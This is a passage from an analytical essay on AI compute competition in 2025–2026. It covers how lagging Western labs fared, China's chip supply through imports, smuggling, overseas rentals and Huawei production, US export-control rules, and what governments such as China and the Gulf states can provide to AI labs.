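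The agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. At roughly two kilowatts each, these would draw 0.65 gigawatts, about an eighth of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic planned to have by the end of 2026. Losing them would set Anthropic back, but it would still be in the lead.

Anthropic may leave first. It is already giving up some older chips, and unconfirmed reports in November said it wouldn't keep the lease beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that he would be happy to have the capacity back but expected Anthropic to want more.

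### Meta

Meta was five months behind the frontier in July 2024, when it released the largest model in its Llama 3 family. Llama 4 disappointed users the following spring, and by February 2026 Meta's lag had grown to 19.5 months. It had plenty of chips throughout. At the end of 2025 its AI lab had about a million H100-equivalents, or 84 per cent as much compute as Anthropic had.

Mark Zuckerberg responded by starting again with new people. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new lab. According to Epoch AI, Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages and delivered soup to some of them by hand. Meta had owned most of its data centres, but it also began to lease more capacity (Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*). From late 2025, it made large leasing deals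 with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

The new lab brought Meta much closer to the frontier. Muse Spark 1.2, released in August 2026, was six months behind. Meta had therefore closed more than a year of its 19.5-month gap in about six months, even if part of that gap only reflected how long it had gone without releasing a model. Meta also sold its models cheaply, and one of them, Muse Glimmer, is small enough to run on a laptop.

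Nobody can separate the effect of Meta's new researchers from that of its added compute. Meta had failed with lots of chips before the researchers came, but its lab's compute also quadrupled during 2025. Meta still hasn't reached the frontier. One of its employees told Axios in August that the company felt behind the leading labs in both its models and how it developed them. In July it was reportedly discussing a $10 billion data centre lease with Anthropic (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026)).

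### Smaller companies

Mistral, a French company that former Meta and Google researchers founded in 2023, was 4.6 months behind the frontier in July 2024, slightly closer than Meta was. Two years later it was 16 months behind. Its models kept improving, but the leaders' improved much faster. Mistral has concentrated on European businesses that want to run a model on their own machines, and many of those customers don't need the best model.

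Among the newer American companies, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, which was founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Spent entirely on compute at the March 2026 price, $2 billion would rent 97,000 H100s for a year, or 8 per cent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, it would have lasted less than three weeks.

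Thinking Machines and Reflection AI looked for work that needs less compute. Thinking Machines began with a service for adapting open-weight models to customers' needs, and later used answers from Kimi K2.5 to help train its own model, Inkling. Reflection AI set out to build American open-weight models as an alternative to DeepSeek's.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, made the more unusual choice to work on research without selling products along the way. It rents TPUs from Google. Sutskever has argued that its $3 billion goes further than it seems, because larger rivals use so much of their compute to serve customers.

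That argument is partly right, but serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest came to about $6 billion, twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. The company's plan depends on finding a method that the leaders have missed. Outsiders can't judge its progress, because it releases no models and so can't appear on any index.

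### What the successes had in common

Neither Anthropic nor Google came from far behind in compute, and Google's DeepMind had slightly more than OpenAI at the end of 2024. No Western developer has reached the frontier with a tenth of the leader's compute. The two successes are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer with that little compute could catch up.

Anthropic and Google also both had people who had been training large language models for years, and both could get non-Nvidia chips. Anthropic's customers, mainly programmers, paid enough to finance its growth, while Google's parent company could afford to wait for returns.

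Meta and SpaceX show that chips and money aren't enough to catch up. Both had more compute than nearly any company outside the leading three, yet lost many months to problems with their models, software or staff. More chips might have helped them recover faster but wouldn't have kept Llama 4 from disappointing.

These patterns come from a handful of companies over less than four years, and which companies count as successes depends heavily on the month in which they are judged. In July 2025 xAI was one month behind, and building data centres quickly looked like the way to catch up. In February 2026 Meta looked hopeless, and by August Google seemed to be losing ground. If Grok 5 ranks first in early 2027, people will credit the Colossus data centres, and the months of delay will look like a sensible investment in software.

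The list also leaves out companies that gave up. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which was very large for the time. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Amazon did much the same with another start-up, Adept, in 2024. Inflection and Adept both had experienced researchers and rich backers, which would look like reasons for their success if they had survived.

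## Can Chinese developers get enough chips to keep up?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese AI companies can together use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about a seventh of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and only 1.6 times what OpenAI alone was using. Another ChinaTalk analyst checked the figure by estimating how much work Chinese AI companies do and also arrived at 2.8 million, but acknowledged a lot of guesswork.

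Chinese companies import some of these chips legally, buy others from smugglers, rent some in other countries and get the rest from Chinese chipmakers. American export controls affect all of these sources.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to send China any chip above certain levels of performance, or the machines that make such chips. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, which is why they apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a long-term trend towards tighter rules, "albeit in fits and starts":

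- **October 2022.** BIS introduced the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines.
- **October 2023.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell to China.
- **December 2024.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and extended the controls to more equipment made abroad.
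- **January 2025.** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. The Trump administration never enforced it.
- **April 2025.** The Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, then relented in July.
- **January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of the much faster H200, case by case.
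- **November 2026.** BIS restricted remote access to chips in other countries and formally scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Legal imports

Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. This figure understates the H20's inference performance, which benefits from its fast memory. When the US government allowed sales again, the Chinese government restricted them.

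Much the same happened with the H200. President Trump agreed to sales to China after a summit with Xi Jinping, on condition that the chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

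Beijing let in very few of the chips. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the latest quarter and had no current plans to send more, but she gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

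These two numbers are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or Reuters' two sources may have been wrong about the size of the stockpile. If the sources were right, neither country is using a stockpile equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, despite a global shortage. That is nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

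ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These imports have drawn less notice but could turn out to be larger. However, the orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing could block these cards too.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The number smuggled could have been as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

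The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Another involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. It then guesses that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light and scales the result up to 530,000 H100-equivalents.

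The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both depend on guesses. The first assumes that 25 per cent of smuggling is discovered. If the share were 10 per cent, that estimate would be two and a half times as large.

Enforcement may have become stricter since then. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company. Grey-market prices suggest that chips are getting harder to buy. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $100,000 per chip) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. But higher prices also give smugglers more reason to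 take the risk.

### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent banned chips legally if the chips stayed in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

Nobody knows exactly how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's total leaves around 900,000 abroad, but the two counts use different methods, so this estimate could easily be off by half. There was certainly enough to rent, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to cloud customers of all kinds.

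The Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November to curb China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres, and it took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

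The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or 300 of the GPUs in a GB200 system. That is tiny by 2026 standards, but 758 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed could still do the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1 in about 100 days.

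The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected operators. These clusters would be awkward for a large training run but useful for experiments and inference. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance needs many chips for recommendations, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether some of them were training a language model at night.

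Existing data centres are harder to control because the chips are already there. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that wants to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs. The government could also grant the licences.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was odd because it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow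 at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and advises companies to challenge the threshold before public comments close on 19 January. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the department cited a 2018 law to skip the usual consultation. A bill that would put remote-access controls into law has passed the House but not the Senate.

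How strictly the government enforces the rule may depend on diplomacy. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi there. He also suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch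 AI's range.

Anthropic cites an analysis that also puts Huawei at 4 per cent in 2026, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's share could fall even if its output grew. For example, its share would halve if it raised output by half while Nvidia tripled its own.

**Lithography.** Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto wafers, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines. Only ASML makes these, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and print each fine pattern in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about twice as good until 2030 and doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines by then.

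**Yields.** A wafer always has some defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the yield, or share of good dies, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei's 2025 chip had two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres, and many of those reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends more on SMIC, Huawei cut the die size to about 4 square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), that change would raise the yield from 26 to 45 per cent, though a smaller die also does less computation.

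**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its chips shows how little comes from China's own HBM producers, CXMT and XMC:

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that is easier to make, probably from CXMT |
| 430,000 | HBM from Samsung that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
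| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 120,000 H100s, or half a per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

Chinese HBM production should then grow quickly. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from about three. Together these make a 99-fold gap (11 times 9), so Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia if it used Chinese HBM alone. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, it would reach 11 per cent.

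### More hopeful estimates for China

SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC. It estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's low forecast, since each die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a usable AI chip. But it implies that Huawei could expand chip production quickly if it obtained more HBM. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) similarly suggests that smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

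TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. In December, it had forecast about half. That would be a large gain for Huawei and its Chinese rivals, but they could gain that share simply because a competitor has left the market.

Huawei's chips also compare better with Nvidia's at running models. An Ascend 950DT may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, if it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting 384 of them in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Tom's Hardware places one version of the Ascend 950 between the H100 and H200 in performance. That is plausible for work that can use 4-bit numbers, because the Ascend's rated speed with them is about the same as the H100's with 8-bit numbers.

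There is much stronger evidence that Chinese companies run good models on Chinese chips than there is that they train their best models on them. Tom's Hardware finds that Chinese chips are starting to compete with Nvidia's for inference but still fall short for training. Beijing seems to agree, since officials told companies in July that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese processors for running them, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. American officials and journalists have also reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on banned American chips.

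### How fast is the supply growing?

There were 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. Companies had imported about 1.2 million of them legally or bought them from Chinese chipmakers, and the rest were smuggled. In 2026 Huawei should add up to 880,000, and the H200s that reached China add perhaps 100,000. Smugglers would add another 480,000 if they brought in as many as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025. That would bring the total to 3.3 million, 1.8 times as much as a year earlier.

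The world's stock of AI compute has been growing at least 2.5-fold a year. Releasing all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would raise China's compute growth to 2.1-fold, still too little to keep pace. The calculation leaves out the graphics cards and China's smaller chipmakers, so the true growth may be higher. But Huawei's chips also take time to install, and the new rule threatens the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

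So far, Chinese developers have had enough chips to follow the leaders, with help from good engineering and distillation, but not enough to catch up. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions when its servers were close to capacity. Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the frontier in the summer.

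### Would tighter controls widen the lead?

Anthropic argues that tighter American controls would keep Chinese developers short of chips. It cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington restricted access further. It also notes that executives at top Chinese developers name a lack of chips as one of their main problems. These executives have less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the effect of the controls, though they may hope that complaining will get them more chips.

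CNAS adds that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, because even an older chip like the H200 uses scarce manufacturing capacity. This argument is strong for new production but weaker for existing H200s, now that Anthropic is giving up 50,000 of them. The best American developers want newer chips, while buyers in China will pay very high prices for old ones. Selling existing H200s to China would do the leading developers little direct harm but would help their rivals a great deal.

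Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, because tighter controls would weaken companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude and leave more chips for Anthropic to rent. Nvidia has the opposite interest. It had 66 per cent of China's AI GPU market in 2024, and analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expect that share to fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years. While he still ran Nvidia, Huang said that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

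During a shortage, losing Chinese orders costs Nvidia less than it seems to, because it can sell most of the chips it makes to other buyers, as it did in March when it moved production from H200s to Rubin. If AI chips become plentiful, each lost Chinese order will cost it much more.

Opponents also argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry by giving Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which it can spend on developing better ones. Anthropic replies that China was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022, through the Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. Events in 2026 support that reply, because Beijing kept out H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so it evidently wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips whatever American policy is. But the controls gave Beijing good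 reason to distrust American supply, and they probably made Chinese companies more willing to accept Huawei's weaker hardware and software.

People also disagree about safety. Anthropic believes that a close race pushes developers to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a lead of a year or two would give democracies time to set rules and make China more willing to negotiate about safety.

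The opposing view is that trying to secure such a lead makes the race worse. Chinese leaders who think the United States wants to shut them out have less reason to trust an offer of talks and more reason to hurry. Creative Strategies thinks China already sees AI as an arms race and will accept higher costs to keep its AI industry running if outside supplies stop.

Anthropic is right that a lead over China gives American developers room to be cautious, but they have to use it. A company that paused for six months might stay ahead of China and still lose its customers to another American developer. A larger lead would therefore improve safety most if American developers also agreed, or the government required them, to slow down when necessary.

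### Before or after 2030

Much of this dispute is about timing. Anthropic expects AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy and the balance of power by 2028. If that is right, the number of chips each side has in the next few years matters most, and China cannot build its own competitive supply that quickly. Any boost the controls give Huawei would come too late. Allowing large numbers of H200s into China, or leaving Southeast Asian data centres open to Chinese developers, would then be a serious mistake for the United States.

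The case for export controls is weaker if the decisive years come later. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to make up for SMIC's less advanced process. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do something similar with much finer circuits. China may also have its own advanced lithography machines and a large HBM industry sometime after 2030. By then, years of guaranteed demand could have made Huawei a much stronger competitor than if Chinese companies had kept buying from Nvidia.

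Even then, catching up would take years. If Huawei made 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 and doubled that share every year, it would match Nvidia around 2035, but its share is currently shrinking. Only a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking or a long slump in American investment would bring that date forward by much.

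## What can a government add to a lab that is behind?

China's compute is growing more slowly than the world's, but its government has some power to decide who uses it. Governments in the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere in Asia are also trying to build up AI developers, or at least data centres. Governments can offer a lab money, electricity and land, steady customers, researchers, chips they already control, or a deal with a country that controls more. When chips are scarce, only the last two directly give a lab more of them.

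### What a state can supply

While chip factories are full, a subsidy adds few chips and mostly helps one buyer get chips that another would have bought. A government can get more for its money by guaranteeing a lab's debts, as Broadcom did for Anthropic. At autumn 2026 prices, 100 megawatts of compute cost about $4 billion a year on short contracts and between $1 billion and $1.9 billion a year on five-year ones. A lab limited to short contracts because suppliers doubt it can pay for five years could therefore get at least twice as much compute from the same budget with a government guarantee.

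Power and land matter most when data centres are the main constraint, as they were in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modelled the economics of AI data centres and found that building quickly matters most. For an American site, a one-year delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. Most of the budget goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so subsidies have to be very large to make much difference. A government may therefore help a lab more by speeding up permits and grid connections than by giving it a grant.

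Plentiful electricity also makes inefficient chips more usable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. A GB200 system gets about 1,200 per megawatt. China can supply the extra power, but it still has to make the chips.

Government orders give a lab revenue it can plan around and borrow against. In January 2026, for example, France's defence ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models across the armed forces. But serving such customers takes chips away from research. Universities, visas and generous salaries help a lab find better methods, which let it do more with the chips it has.

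The most direct remedy is pooling, in which the government gives one lab chips that others were using. But governments own few chips themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them grows almost sixfold in five years. Even in the US, Congress approved only $30 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the government's programme to give researchers compute. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding. A government that wants a large pool must therefore take chips from companies or pay to use them.

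### Are China's leading labs state projects?

Private owners control most of these labs. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund until June 2026, when it raised over $7 billion in its first outside funding. Liang put in a controlling share of that round, and the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). He repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

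State money came in with the second round, in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identifies them from company records. The new investors together hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and an arm of the state-backed broker Citic Securities each provided about 7.7 per cent of the round, so each owns around 1.3 per cent of the company. China Telecom also invested. These stakes are too small to give the state control, although Chinese officials have other ways to influence a company.

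The round also shows that money can do little about a compute shortage. It reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion, which would cover less than five months of Anthropic's compute spending. At late-October prices on China's grey market, the whole sum would have bought at most 140,000 H200s, with nothing left for buildings or staff. That many chips would provide about 8 per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

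The Chinese state has spent far more on infrastructure than on stakes in labs. Meta-Guide, a reference website, cites a Bank of America projection that government would supply up to 400 billion yuan of China's 600 to 700 billion yuan of AI investment in 2025. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is a second-hand forecast. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reports that one large programme, Eastern Data, Western Computing, has created eight computing hubs, many of them inland, and attracted more than $28 billion. The programme also led to overbuilding, low use and cancelled projects, and Beijing now requires evidence that new sites will be used.

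The chips are also scattered. In 2023, a year into the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025). The National Unified Computing Power Network in the latest Five-Year Plan is meant to address this by pooling compute across the country and sending each job to a centre with room for it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the consultant Kendra Schaefer reads this as an attempt to get more out of existing hardware because of the export controls. Such a network is much less useful for a frontier training run than for small jobs and inference.

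Beijing's clearest intervention in 2026 left Chinese labs with fewer chips. The government refused to let in about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, the equivalent of seven Horinger data centres. It seems to have put Huawei's growth ahead of the needs of DeepSeek or Alibaba, and therefore ahead of reaching the AI frontier as soon as possible.

### Is there a national AGI project?

Experts disagree about how much China's leaders care about AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that they aimed to spread AI through the economy. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that they want both this and AGI. It points out that Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI, and that the state builds compute centres and funds research programmes. ChinaTalk's *How China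 Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the Five-Year Plan mentions AGI separately from general-purpose large models, but describes interest in AGI as a movement that scientists started and that is gradually gaining influence in Beijing.

These accounts differ over what China's leaders intend, but none describes a single lab with a large share of the country's chips. Such a lab could exist in secret, since so little is public about Chinese clusters that the Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for them as lower bounds. But two thirds of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 would have filled about 16 data centres the size of Horinger, which together would have drawn around 2.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size partly from satellite images, so 16 such sites, or one enormous site, would be hard to hide, though a smaller secret project would be much easier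 to miss.

### What if China pooled its chips?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated how much compute China could gather in a single national project. It started from an estimate that China had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute, while DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. If Beijing pooled two thirds of the country's chips, the national project would have 10 per cent of the world's compute. The forecasters expected the leading American developer to have 15 to 20 per cent by 2026 or 2027, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. They considered this scenario generous to China because it assumed weak enforcement of the chip controls and very fast pooling, starting in 2026 and almost complete by 2027.

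**China's share.** The 15 per cent matched Epoch AI's count of large clusters in May 2025. Newer estimates vary, mostly because they count different things. As a share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, China had:

- 6 per cent, counting only legal imports and Chinese-made chips
- about 10 per cent with smuggled chips, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records since 2022 (the United States got 72 per cent)
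- 14 per cent with chips rented in other countries.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of compute at 5 per cent when measured in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent when measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The gigawatt figure is the wrong one for a race between labs.

China's share of the world's AI compute is probably falling, though the forecasters expected it to hold steady through 2027. China might have 3.3 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2026, out of at least 50 million worldwide, or less than 7 per cent.

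The forecast has done better on the American leader's share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI quadruples its compute in 2026 while the world's triples, its share will rise to roughly 13 to 20 per cent.

**Pooling.** It hasn't happened. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and many others still hold their own chips and compete with each other.

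The table shows the same calculation with the newer estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. For the American leader in 2026, the lower figure is for Anthropic if it reaches its planned 5 gigawatts with chips as efficient as those in its 2025 fleet, and the higher figure is for OpenAI if its fleet quadruples.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute inside China | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Two thirds of it, in one project | 1.3 | 2.2 |
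| Leading American developer | 1.74 | 4.3 to 7 |
| American lead | 1.4 times | 2 to 3.2 times |

At the end of 2025, a Chinese national project would have been closer to the American leader than the forecasters expected. If it had also used two thirds of the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, it would have been slightly ahead. That opportunity is shrinking because the American leaders are adding compute much faster, and Chinese companies may lose many of the rented chips under the new rule on remote access.

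Pooling would still help one lab a great deal. If DeepSeek had 1 per cent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, it had about an eleventh as much as OpenAI. That is a lag of 1.7 years, assuming both labs' compute grows fourfold a year and leaving aside their methods. If pooling left the American lead at 2 to 3.2 times, the lag would be 6 to 10 months.

In practice the gain would be smaller. The 3.3 million includes Huawei chips of several generations, Nvidia's slow H20s, and small batches of smuggled servers. Many are used to recommend videos to ByteDance's users or answer questions from Alibaba's. Taking those away would reduce the companies' revenue. Replacing half a dozen competing labs with one would also mean fewer independent attempts to find better methods. If the chosen lab then had a failure like Meta's Llama 4, China would have no good alternative.

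Pooling is also less necessary than the forecast suggests. The AI Futures Project expected a pooled Chinese effort to stay three to six months behind. Moonshot and Alibaba were about five months behind in August 2026 without such an effort. Distillation, good engineering and the spread of methods evidently achieved much of what the forecasters thought would take a national project.

### The Gulf

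The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, and have used diplomacy to get chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the US government let G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, each licence allowed up to about 89,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of OpenAI's fleet a month later.

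The United Arab Emirates got much better terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the country's government agencies and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include Abu Dhabi's national champion G42, its cloud business Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026). But G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again.

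Much of this compute will serve American developers. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That is enough for about 96,000 GB300s, equal to 14 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and the full gigawatt would bring this to 70 per cent. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Musk have announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. A lab that is behind can thus get help from a foreign government, which in xAI's case means power and a site.

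Humain's plans have advanced slowly. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. In October 2026 it announced a programme with Nvidia for around 27,000, less than a twentieth as many, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027.

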